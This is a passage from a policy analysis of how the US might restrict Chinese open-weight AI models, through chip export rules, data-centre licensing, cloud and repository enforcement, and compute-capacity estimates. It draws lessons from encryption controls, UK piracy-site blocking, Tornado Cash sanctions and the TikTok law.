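Data centres will have to find out who owns their large customers, which in practice is a know-your-customer duty. But the test is where the customer is from, regardless of which model it runs. A Portuguese company could use these chips to serve DeepSeek's models to all of Europe, and that alone would not require a licence. A Chinese company could run more than twenty copies of Kimi K3 and stay below the threshold.

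Congress may give BIS wider powers. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access*, 2026). The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's access to a controlled item through a network connection, including a cloud service (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). According to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, the narrower Senate version covers only rented infrastructure, so a Chinese company could avoid it by training on a managed platform, where the cloud provider runs more of the software. The institute wants the bill to include platforms on which customers train or operate AI models. It also thinks the House text might let BIS control access to American models directly. Mayer Brown (2026) warns that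 if BIS already has that power, as the June order to Anthropic implied, it could issue similar orders to other companies that sell AI through the cloud.

Either bill would affect the use of open-weight models by controlling access to chips, because the export rules don't cover published weights. BIS could stop a foreign customer from using controlled American chips remotely, whatever the customer ran on them. Neither bill would let BIS stop an American company from running a Chinese model in the United States.

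### Can a US ban reach the companies that matter?

*US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) makes the most direct case for using repositories and cloud providers as enforcers. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, wants a ban on any model, open or closed, that fails a government safety assessment. He answers the objection that attackers would download a banned model anyway by saying that they would still need somewhere to get the weights or somewhere to run them. He names Hugging Face as a source of weights and Amazon, Google and Microsoft as places to run them, and argues that American law can reach all four. The ban would push the model underground and make it unattractive to ordinary companies.

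He is right about ordinary companies. All four firms are American, and Hugging Face could easily follow an order naming a specific model, as could the cloud providers in their own model catalogues. The cloud providers can't see what runs on rented machines, but that matters less for ordinary companies. If using the model were illegal, a bank's lawyers would tell its engineers to delete it, whether or not Amazon could detect it. A ban on one model that had failed a test would also be easier to define, and probably to defend in court, than a ban on everything from China. It would still need a legal basis, and the emergency powers available now are open to challenge.

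The companies would be reluctant to enforce a restriction. PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* (2026) lists Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face among the signatories of July's open letter in defence of open weights. The signatories asked Washington to avoid "premature restrictions on open models", according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions*. Amazon apparently did not sign. The companies would presumably obey a valid order, but they have the money to challenge it first, and after a few weeks of litigation most of the initial demand for a new model would have passed.

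MacCarthy is much less convincing about attackers, who do not have to use any of the four companies. LLaMA spread by torrent in 2023, and anyone who had downloaded a model before the ban could pass it on. An attacker can also rent machines from Amazon under a false name, and Amazon would have no routine way to tell which model was on them. Attacks can take little computing, as the Firefox attacks built with GLM-5.3 did.

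MacCarthy compares the ban to laws against guns and child sexual abuse material, which governments enforce even though some people break them. The comparison with abuse material is a fair answer to the objection that a law is useless unless everyone obeys it. But such material is illegal almost everywhere, so a site that moves abroad usually still has to hide from the police. A model banned in the United States could be legal in Singapore and sold there by a respectable company. MacCarthy accepts that facilities and customers outside American jurisdiction are the real enforcement problem, and he looks to cooperation with China to solve it.

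### How far US law follows American companies abroad

American cloud providers have data centres in dozens of countries, and a US order would bind some of these operations more firmly than others. A foreign branch is legally part of the American company, while a foreign subsidiary is a separate company under local law, even if the American parent owns all of it. Most US sanctions bind American companies and their foreign branches but not their foreign subsidiaries. The main exceptions are the sanctions on Iran and Cuba.

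In practice the parent company has a lot of control either way. If Microsoft's engineers in Washington State manage the catalogue of models for every region, they can remove a model everywhere at once. An order that covered only American customers would leave Microsoft free to keep serving the model in Frankfurt or Tokyo, and the company would have a commercial reason to do so. A worldwide order would put American cloud providers at a disadvantage against every local competitor.

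Host countries might also object. Heim and colleagues note that global cloud providers already face contradictory demands from the country where they are based and the countries where they keep their servers. The CLOUD Act, which Congress passed in 2018 to let American investigators obtain data that American companies store abroad, has been in conflict with European privacy law ever since. Amazon has responded to European worries about American control by setting up a separate cloud in Germany, run by German companies that it owns. A US order to remove a Chinese model from that cloud would confirm those worries, particularly while EU agencies are testing such models.

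Export law extends further because it can apply to chips wherever they are. The November rule does this for covered American chips, even inside foreign-made machines. The United States could in theory go beyond that and supply chips only to data centres that agree not to serve a banned model. Heim and colleagues discuss a similar "club approach", in which countries get advanced chips only if they adopt common rules for overseeing computing power. They warn that it could hurt American chipmakers and would work only while the United States and its allies kept their lead in chips. It would also be hard to check whether data centres were serving a banned model, for the same reason that cloud providers cannot check this on the machines they rent out.

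### Where the customers could go

When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, its customers had nowhere else to get it, but customers who lose access to an open-weight model can find the identical model with another host, often within the hour. Many hosts accept requests in the same format, popularized by OpenAI, so a developer may need to change only an address and an access key. A startup in Brazil that used GLM-5.2 through an American host could switch to a Chinese or European one and notice little except a different price and a slight delay.

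American customers would find it harder to move to a foreign host if the ban covered use as well as supply, because their government could fine them and use the host's invoices as evidence. Many would also be unwilling to send confidential data to a company in China, so a ban on American hosts would mean switching to a different model. Some users outside the United States would also switch models for convenience, since they may already keep all their data with Amazon or Microsoft.

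Others would download the weights from ModelScope and run them on their own machines. A model the size of Kimi K3 needs dozens of data-centre chips and people who know how to manage them, so mainly large companies, universities and governments could do this. Smaller models run on a single workstation. Once customers run a model themselves, no host can report how much they use it or cut off their access. A government watching for misuse would then know less than when those customers were paying an American host.

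Heim and colleagues expected this kind of movement, and warned that a country acting alone would push malicious users and risky projects towards places with less oversight. They hoped governments would adopt common standards, as they have done through the Financial Action Task Force to fight money laundering. Without such standards, American hosts subject to a US serving restriction would lose the most business in countries with the best local alternatives. The number of customers who could leave at once would depend on how many suitable chips the foreign hosts had.

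## Could data centres abroad serve the users who are cut off?

Foreign hosts have enough chips to serve many of the people who would lose access to a banned model, though probably not all of them at once. A single server can run one copy of even a very large model, but serving millions of people takes tens of thousands of chips, and most suitable chips are already in use. Nvidia, a US company, designs most of the best chips, which gives the US government some influence over hosts it cannot regulate directly.

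### How much hardware one copy needs

A chip running a language model reads the weights over and over at great speed, so they normally have to fit in the fast memory attached to the chips. The space they take up is:

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers commonly publish weights at 16 or 8 bits per parameter, and hosts often compress them to 4. At 4 bits, a model with 2 trillion parameters needs about 1,000 GB of memory. Nvidia's B200, an accelerator (a chip built for AI work), holds up to 192 GB, so the weights alone need at least six. A model with 30 billion parameters needs only 15 GB, which fits on one consumer graphics card with 32 GB. At 16 bits, the same model would need 60 GB and would not fit.

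| Model | Parameters | Weights at 4 bits | Least hardware that holds the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small open model | 30 billion | 15 GB | One gaming card |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 336 GB | Two 192 GB accelerators |
| A very large open model | 2 trillion | 1,000 GB | Six 192 GB accelerators |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | Eight 192 GB accelerators |

The memory a model needs depends on its total number of parameters, even if it uses only a fraction of them for each token, because the next token may need different ones. The model also needs working memory for each conversation, which grows with the length of the text. Eight accelerators have 1,536 GB in total, which leaves about 136 GB for conversations once Kimi K3's parameters are loaded.

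Servers with eight accelerators are a standard product. They cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, which is too much for a hobbyist but not for a university, a medium-sized company or a well-funded criminal group. Any of them could also rent one by the hour.

### From one copy to millions of users

A single copy can answer many people at once, because the chip can use each weight it reads for several requests. But every request adds arithmetic and working memory, so a host with more traffic needs more chips. A rough rule for the arithmetic is:

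operations per token ≈ 2 × active parameters

OpenRouter's traffic gives a rough idea of how many chips would be needed. The six Chinese models in its top nine handled 111 trillion tokens in the week to November 22. If each had as many active parameters as DeepSeek-V3 (37 billion), the traffic took about 8 × 10^24 operations. An H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 2.4 × 10^20 operations in a week, so the traffic would have needed around 34,000 H100s. Hosts often get much less than 40% when generating text, and at 10% the figure would be about 136,000. Newer models may also have more active parameters, which would raise the estimate. Hosts can reduce the work by storing the results of prompts that customers send repeatedly, which would lower it.

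These numbers are large for a new hosting company but modest for a government or a big cloud provider. They also exclude everything that doesn't pass through OpenRouter.

### When the same ability fits on a gaming card

A restriction that relies on scarce hardware lasts only until a smaller model can do the same thing. In the latest estimate for consumer hardware, from 2025, Epoch AI found that models running on one RTX 5090, a gaming card costing under $2,500, matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. According to Longterm Wiki's list of Epoch's results, the lag was six months on Artificial Analysis's general index, seven months on two sets of academic questions (GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro), and twelve months on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers.

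The true lag is probably somewhat longer. Epoch AI warned that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks. A small model also has less room to store facts, and answering exam questions well does not show that it can carry out a 32-step attack on a network.

In October 2025 the best open models of any size were about three months behind closed ones. Open models that can run on a gaming card lag closed ones by 6 to 12 months, which suggests that the need for expensive hardware kept a capability off gaming cards for another three to nine months after it appeared in a large open model. The comparison is loose because the two estimates use different tests, but it means that a government relying on hardware limits should plan on months of extra protection rather than years.

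Epoch AI has described open models that run on a personal computer as accessible to billions of people. That is an exaggeration if the computer needs a $2,500 graphics card, but it matters little for misuse whether billions of people can afford the card or only tens of millions.

Limits on larger machines also weaken over time. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's total capacity from AI chips has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. At that rate, a cap that allows a foreign host a fixed share of the world's chips would let it use more than three times as much computing capacity a year later.

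### How much capacity China has

China is the obvious place for displaced customers to go, since most of the leading open-weight developers already sell access from there, but its data centres are much smaller than the largest American ones. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the largest in the country. They counted the cooling units on each building in satellite images, then estimated how much heat the units could remove and, from that, how much power the computers inside could use. They estimated a total of 286 megawatts for four densely cooled buildings. From Huawei's chip sales, they estimated that about 105,000 of its Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs were running there.

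Horinger's computing power is equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to remain far behind it until at least 2028.

A fourteenfold gap matters a great deal in a race to train the best model, but less for serving an existing one. By the rough arithmetic above, Horinger alone could handle between about 60% and more than 200% of the Chinese traffic in OpenRouter's top nine, if Huawei devoted the whole site to it. China also has many other chips. Cottier and Bye estimate that Huawei had sold 907,000 910C chips by the end of March 2026, equivalent to about 690,000 H100s at their conversion rate. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have also ended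 up in China, which is over five times the power capacity of Horinger's four buildings. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) describes the data.

Chinese developers can now serve customers without Nvidia chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese-made chips already run popular models. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. DeepSeek also published its inference code for Ascend chips, which could help other hosts serve models on them.

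Spare capacity is the harder problem. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad because it cannot make enough for Chinese buyers. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that holds the model's weights. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028.

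There are shortages outside China too. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found in June that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the world's capacity to produce them. American customers arriving all at once would therefore have to outbid existing ones. Many would pay more or get slower answers, and some would switch to a different model.

### Capacity in South-East Asia and the Gulf

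Chinese companies already rent a lot of computing power abroad, much of it in South-East Asia. In October the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that overseas data centres could supply about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027 (Chan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*). That estimate came before the November rule, which was meant to prevent this use of overseas data centres.

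The Gulf states have money, energy and American permission to buy chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised the Emirati company G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips each. Cottier and Bye count each chip of this generation as 2.5 H100s, so each company's allowance equals about 87,500 H100s, slightly more than Horinger. The companies may not be running that many chips, and both have plans for them that don't involve a banned model. But the Emirates' own K2-Think is built on Qwen, so a Gulf host would have its own reasons to keep serving Chinese open models.

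Hosts in both regions depend on Nvidia, and Huawei has few chips to sell them instead. BIS also warned in May 2025 that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world risks breaking US export rules, because Huawei probably made them with American technology. The US cannot enforce these rules inside China, but a Malaysian or Saudi company that wants to keep buying from Nvidia has to take the warning seriously.

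### What the November rule controls

The November 19, 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the strongest American attempt so far to control what happens in foreign data centres. It requires a licence once a data centre supplies Chinese companies with more computing power than about 760 H100 chips provide. According to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around the limits on physical shipments by renting the same chips in a third country.

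*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), refers to "training or running" advanced models and cites weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation as the dangers. BIS will judge applications case by case. Data centres that were already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence or face future export restrictions.

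The rule now also requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with headquarters or a parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. If a government tolerates evasion, BIS threatens import restrictions and tighter controls on that government's own chip purchases.

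The licence requirement applies to the chips, although AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) describes the rule as treating remote access as an export. The rule gives BIS no power over the services of a data centre that has no covered chips.

Comparing different companies that run the same weights shows how limiting a company's computing power differs from restricting a model. In the cases below, we assume that the French and Malaysian hosts have no Chinese owner and do not rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

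| Arrangement | Does the November rule require a licence? |
|---|---|
| A Malaysian data centre rents 5,000 H100s to DeepSeek for training | Yes |
| It rents them to DeepSeek to serve customers in Brazil | Yes |
| A Malaysian company downloads DeepSeek's weights and sells access itself | Only for new chips, because they are going to Malaysia |
| A French company does the same | No |
| An American company does the same in Malaysia | No, but the exporter must report new chips |

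A Chinese developer that published its weights can therefore lose access to chips in a foreign country while its model stays on sale there. The boundary is not entirely clear, because the rule covers computing power supplied "to or for" a Chinese company. BIS might argue that a host sharing its revenue with DeepSeek was working for DeepSeek. That would be hard to argue about a host that only downloads the weights under the MIT licence, since it owes the developer nothing.

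Chinese companies expect the rule to hurt their training most. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, said it "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay the company's next models. Alibaba warned that the rule could affect plans for data centres abroad. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, and thinks Chinese laboratories may move training home and serve customers from overseas.

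The threshold makes that plausible, because a company can serve a model from many separate sites. By the same rough arithmetic as before, 760 H100s at 40% of peak speed could handle about 2.5 trillion tokens a week. A Chinese company might stay under the limit at each of several sites, but Morrison Foerster points out that BIS adds up data centres that are networked to share resources and balance workloads. If a service automatically sends each request to the least busy site, its sites could well count as one data centre.

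### The Megaspeed and Apex listings

Days after the rule took effect, Commerce added seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates the decision to November 23, and *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) dates it to November 24. Most of the companies belong to or have ties to Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that American investigators suspect of sending restricted Nvidia chips to China. Another, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is an Alibaba subsidiary.

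Apex signed a service agreement with Megaspeed in January 2024. A person close to Alibaba told Bloomberg that the agreement let Megaspeed rent computing power to Alibaba. In June Apex paid up to $474 million in advance, and customs records show that Megaspeed began importing Nvidia chips within a week. The same person described the payment as a deposit, which is normal for young cloud companies that need a guaranteed customer before they can buy chips.

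Commerce said there was a significant risk that the companies were or could become involved in diverting chips, but Bloomberg reported that Commerce's specific findings about Apex were unclear. Alibaba says Apex never diverted restricted chips and promises to fight the listing. Megaspeed has also denied wrongdoing. Singapore is running its own inquiry, and its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said the chips had only passed through the country.

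BIS will now presume that it should refuse licences to sell these companies American technology, which could seriously limit how many chips Alibaba can rent through them. But as with any Entity List entry, other hosts can still use the published weights, here Qwen's. The companies were listed for suspected chip diversion, so listing would also be an odd tool to use against a company that bought its chips legally and only ran a model the US government disliked.

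### Could a chip licence forbid serving a named model?

BIS could try to use its control over chips to restrict model serving by adding a condition to licences. A Saudi company, for example, might get its Nvidia chips only if it promised not to serve GLM-5.3 or let its cloud customers do so. BIS has not announced such a condition, but it has taken steps towards one.

Its January 2026 licensing policy already requires some chip buyers to screen their remote users. The November rule goes further by exempting commercial recommender systems, which choose what people see in online shops and on social media. So whether a data centre needs a licence can already depend on what its chips are used for.

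The legal obstacles are smaller than for a ban inside the United States. The Berman Amendment, which protects informational materials, limits the president's emergency powers but not the 2018 export control act. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. BIS would still have to explain why a file that its own regulations treat as public was dangerous enough to justify the condition, and American companies would have stronger grounds to sue than foreign ones.

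Geography is a bigger problem, because a licence condition can bind only buyers who need a licence. Companies in the Gulf and most buyers in the five diversion-risk countries need one, but a typical host in France or Japan does not. American companies in the five countries are also exempt, so the US government would need a separate order to stop them. To cover the rest of the world, BIS would need a global licensing system like the one in the abandoned AI Diffusion rule.

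Licence conditions would also take effect slowly, because they would apply only to new shipments and millions of chips are already installed. BIS could write a rule for the installed chips, as it did in November for data centres that later take on large Chinese customers. Each condition would have to refer to a list of models that BIS could update, because a licence can last for years, while an open model may stay among the leaders for only a few months. A foreign government might reasonably object to its companies promising to obey lists that Washington has not written yet.

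American officials could easily check compliance by companies that sell access to a model by name, because they could read the price list or send the model a question. Checking companies that rent out machines would be much harder, because those companies cannot reliably see what their customers run. The greatest strength of this approach is probably that BIS could threaten to withhold future chips from a host that ignored obvious violations. A growing cloud company needs a new shipment every year, and one banned model is unlikely to be worth losing it.

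That threat is strongest while Huawei has little to sell abroad. If BIS used it often, buyers would have more reason to wait for Chinese chips or to finance other suppliers. Tencent's Lau already expects Chinese companies to rely on domestic chips in the long run. The threat would also work best against large hosts that serve ordinary customers. An attacker who needs one server can rent it from a small company, buy it second-hand, or use chips that someone imported before the condition existed.

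## What do earlier attempts to control copyable files show?

Governments have tried before to restrict software and media that people can easily copy. The United States controlled exports of encryption software, sanctioned the cryptocurrency service Tornado Cash and passed a law against TikTok. British courts ordered internet providers to block piracy websites. In each case the government relied heavily on companies to enforce the restriction, because there were too many users to pursue one by one.

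| Case | What the government restricted | Who had to comply | Closest equivalent for open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption, until 2000 | Exports of strong encryption | Mainly software companies | A licence before publication |
| Piracy sites, 2012–2014 | Access to named websites | Six internet providers | Blocking repositories |
| Tornado Cash, 2022–2025 | Dealings with a program on a blockchain | Everyone under US jurisdiction | Sanctions on a model |
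| TikTok, from 2024 | Distribution and hosting of an app | App stores and hosting companies | A ban on storing or serving a model |

### Encryption in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until 1996 the US government treated most encryption products as munitions, and exporting one usually required a licence naming the foreign customer. According to the National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), a main purpose was to delay the spread of strong encryption. Senior intelligence officials accepted that they would intercept less in the long run, but they wanted more time before that happened. A national ban on an open-weight model can usually achieve no more than a delay either.

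The rules depended partly on the length of the key. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, and so doubles the work of guessing the right one. From 1992, companies could easily export certain products with 40-bit keys, which a personal computer of the time could break in about a month. A 56-bit key takes about 65,000 times as much work. The government relaxed its rules for 56-bit products in 1998, but by then customers wanted 128 bits.

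The controls also weakened encryption inside the United States, where no law restricted its use. In *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, Diffie and Landau (2000) explain that a typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Building a second, stronger version for Americans was expensive and showed foreign customers that they were getting the worse product. They opposed the controls but judged that the policy had worked for about forty of its fifty years.

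The policy worked much less well against free software. In June 1991 the American programmer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), an email encryption program with much longer keys than the export rules allowed. In *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary*, Zimmermann (2001) recalls asking a friend to mark one of the first online postings "US only", but the label didn't stop foreigners from downloading the program. By September 1992 volunteers had helped him release a better version in ten foreign languages. In *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary*, Zimmermann (2021) says the criminal investigation that followed made PGP more popular.

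Federal prosecutors dropped the Zimmermann case on January 11, 1996, according to IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996). They left open whether putting software on the internet counted as exporting it. Critics quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Software Writer Won't Be Prosecuted* called the law unenforceable because the technology was already all over the world. They also pointed out that anyone could legally ship the same code abroad on paper. MIT Press had published PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that computers could easily scan.

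Foreign companies were meanwhile selling their own encryption. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) lists 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than in December 1997, and at least 167 of the 805 used strong encryption. A group that campaigned against the controls paid for part of the survey, and a count of products does not show how many people used them. But some foreign companies benefited. The German company Brokat offered banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers and won half of the European market for internet banking software.

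In January 2000 the US government gave up most of its controls on encryption exports. Companies could now export almost any encryption product to private customers outside embargoed countries after a technical review, and people who published free source code only had to notify the government. When the European Union removed most of its own controls that summer, the US government loosened its rules again to match. Diffie and Landau attribute the change to online commerce, foreign competition, open-source software, pressure from Congress, and the military's wish to buy commercial products.

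The government did not accept that the controls had failed. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) argued that they could still be very effective because a core group of companies supplied much of the world's encryption. The bureau (now BIS) was assessing its own rules, but it admitted that proprietary encryption was easier to control than open-source encryption.

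Open weights are much more like PGP than like the commercial products, since anyone can copy them and the developer has no list of customers. But PGP also shows that making a file free does not automatically lead to mass use. Diffie and Landau wrote nine years after PGP's release that only a minuscule fraction of the world's communications was encrypted, partly because encryption was still hard to build into other products. The people who most wanted to hide their messages could still do so.

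### Blocking piracy sites in Britain

The best measurements of how blocking affects ordinary users come from film piracy. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) studied three rounds of court orders in the United Kingdom that required six internet providers, with 98% of the market, to block piracy websites. The orders cut off the usual routes to pirated films without removing any films from the internet.

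Because the blocks affected nearly everyone at once, the researchers had no untouched group for comparison. They instead compared heavy users of the blocked sites with light users, reasoning that a block should change the habits of heavy users most. In simplified form, they estimated:

% change in visits = general trend + β × earlier monthly visits to the blocked sites

The 2014 data cover 24,620 people whose computers recorded the sites they visited during the three months before the blocks and the three months after. For 2012 and 2013, the tracking company provided only averages for ten groups of users, so those results are less precise.

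| | May 2012 | November 2013 | November 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites blocked | 1 (The Pirate Bay) | 19 | 53 |
| Visits to blocked sites | Down 80–95% | Down 80–90% | Down 88% |
| Visits to other piracy sites | Up at torrent sites | Down at file-storage sites, no fall at torrent sites | Down |
| Use of virtual private networks (VPNs), which get around blocks | Up | Up | No clear change |
| Affected users' visits to paid streaming sites | No lasting change | Up 8% | Up 7–12% |

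Blocking one site mostly sent people to others. The heaviest users of The Pirate Bay went from 231 visits a month to 12, while their visits to other torrent sites rose from 80 to 103. Their total visits fell sharply, but piracy may have fallen less, because one visit can produce several downloads. *Website Blocking Revisited*, an earlier paper from the same project, describes the effect on total piracy as small.

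Blocking many sites worked better. In 2014, someone who had made ten more monthly visits to the blocked sites than another user increased their paid streaming by roughly 10% more. But affected users visited paid sites only about twice a month, so the average gain was one extra visit every four to six months.

Danaher and colleagues think the difference comes from the effort of finding a new site. People who lost The Pirate Bay already knew other sites, but people who lost 19 or 53 sites at once had to search for new ones and work out whether they were safe. The 2013 results support this explanation. Visits fell at the sites that stored films, which people often reached through the blocked link sites, but not at torrent sites, which worked differently. If people had become more afraid of the law, visits to both kinds of site should have fallen.

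The study followed users for only three months after each block, so the effects may have faded later as people found new sites. The researchers declined to estimate how much piracy fell at unblocked sites in 2014, because heavy users were already visiting them less. Their research centre receives gifts from the film industry, though they say nobody outside the team controlled the work.

A government that blocked only Hugging Face's copy of a model would probably get a result like the one in 2012, since many developers already know ModelScope. Blocking several repositories and the main mirrors together would work better. It might still work less well than it did against film piracy, because people who watch pirated films look for a new one every few days, and a developer who wants GLM-5.3 has to find it only once.

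Deleting pirated files can reduce piracy more than blocking links to them. Danaher and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that digital sales of Hollywood films rose by 6.5% to 8.5% after the US government shut down Megaupload in 2012. The site stored more than 25 petabytes of mostly pirated material. When the German authorities closed Kino.to, which mostly provided links to films stored elsewhere, new link sites replaced it. Like Megaupload, Hugging Face stores the files itself, but an order to delete a leading Chinese model there would usually leave a complete copy on ModelScope.

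### Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash is a program on the Ethereum blockchain, a public ledger of cryptocurrency transactions. It hides where money came from. Users deposit a fixed sum, such as one ether, in a shared pool and later withdraw it to a new address. If 1,000 people have each deposited one ether, an outsider cannot easily tell whose money is leaving. In 2020 the developers gave up their power to change the program.

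On August 8, 2022, the Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, which it said criminals had used to launder more than $7 billion. GitHub, where the developers kept the source code, removed it the same day and suspended their accounts. The main Tornado Cash websites also went offline. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, soon put a copy of the code back on GitHub. In September the Treasury explained that the sanctions did not forbid Americans from copying, publishing or discussing the code, which meant GitHub had gone further than required. GitHub then restored the original.

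Because the ledger is public, economists could count transactions before and after the sanctions. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that average weekly transactions fell by 72%. Deposits fell from 1,184 a week to 307. Other causes may have contributed, since cryptocurrency prices had been falling for months and the researchers had no unsanctioned service for comparison. But the drop came so suddenly after the announcement that the sanctions probably caused most of it.

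Tornado Cash remained usable, however. Many users withdrew their money at first, but the amount held in the pools later recovered. From the sanctions to December 2023, when the data end, average holdings were higher than before the sanctions in every pool except the largest, which took deposits of 100 ether. The researchers could not tell which users were American, so they could not say how many people broke the law and how many were foreigners still free to use it.

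Brownworth and colleagues also studied "builders", the companies that assemble Ethereum transactions into blocks. After a federal judge upheld the sanctions in August 2023, builders responsible for 89% of blocks stopped including Tornado Cash transactions. Among the large builders, Titan then handled nearly all of the remaining Tornado Cash transactions. It had built about 11% of blocks since its launch. Money did not seem to be its motive, because blocks with Tornado Cash transactions paid lower fees. One willing company was enough to keep the service running, but users depended on that company continuing to include their transactions.

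The sanctions failed in court. According to Paul Hastings' *A Whirlwind of Change*, the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit held in November 2024 that the parts of Tornado Cash that nobody could alter were not the "property" of a foreign national or entity. The Treasury's emergency powers therefore did not cover them. The lower court had compared the program to a vending machine, but the appeals judges rejected the comparison because a vending machine has an owner, according to Venable's *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025).

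The U.S. Department of the Treasury took Tornado Cash off its sanctions list on March 21, 2025, according to its *Notice* (2025) to a federal court in Texas. Steptoe's *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following the Fifth Circuit's Decision* reports that the department described the decision as discretionary and kept one of the founders on the list. Prosecutors continued their case against the founders. In August 2025 a jury convicted one of them, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business but could not agree on the more serious charges.

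The Tornado Cash ruling could make it harder to use sanctions against weights that a foreign developer has published. An American company could argue that the copy on its own server is not foreign property. The comparison is imperfect because someone controls each copy of a model, whereas nobody controlled the Tornado Cash program. The ruling binds only federal courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, and it would not protect payments to the developer or contracts with it.

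### TikTok

Congress's April 2024 law against TikTok explicitly put the burden on companies and did not penalize users. It gave the app's Chinese owner, ByteDance, until January 19, 2025 to sell its American business. If ByteDance missed the deadline, app stores could no longer distribute or update TikTok in the United States, and hosting companies could no longer support it. A company that violated the law could be fined up to $5,000 for each American user who gained access as a result, which for TikTok's 170 million American users could in theory total $850 billion.

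TikTok shut down for American users on the evening of January 18, the day after the Supreme Court upheld the law, and Apple and Google removed it from their app stores. It came back about 14 hours later, after Donald Trump, who was to take office the next day, promised to delay the ban and protect the companies from penalties. On January 20 he ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days.

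Companies disagreed about how far to trust that promise. TikTok's hosting partners resumed service almost immediately, but Apple and Google returned the app to their stores only on February 13, after the attorney general had assured them in writing that they would not face penalties. Congress had not changed the law, so a later administration might still have tried to collect penalties. Trump extended the delay several times, until ByteDance handed control of the American business to a new joint venture in January 2026.

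Large majorities in both houses of Congress voted for the TikTok law, and the Supreme Court upheld it unanimously, but it had little effect once President Trump decided not to enforce it. He had tried to ban TikTok himself in 2020, but by 2025 he had a large following on the app and did not want to be the president who took it away. Far fewer voters would notice the loss of a Chinese open-weight model. The pressure not to enforce a ban would come mainly from companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft, which campaigned against one in the summer of 2026.

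In the days before the deadline, hundreds of thousands of American users joined Xiaohongshu, another Chinese app, which the law did not name. A ban on one Chinese model could similarly move its users to another.

Congress could adapt the TikTok law to open weights by making repositories and cloud companies liable for storing or serving a named model. This would require a new statute, because the existing one covers apps on which users have accounts and share content. The effect would also be weaker, because people could keep running models they had already downloaded, whereas TikTok cannot work without its servers.

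### Companies, casual users and determined ones

Large companies complied quickly in all the recent cases. GitHub, Apple and Google acted within a day, and the British internet providers took a few weeks. But companies also responded to how serious the government seemed. Most Ethereum builders waited for a court ruling before excluding Tornado Cash, and TikTok's hosts resumed service as soon as they had a promise from the next president.

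Casual use fell sharply when the convenient route disappeared, even though another route existed. This is somewhat encouraging for a government that wants fewer people to use a model. It should not expect the same percentages, though, because visits to piracy sites and cryptocurrency deposits are poor proxies for running a language model.

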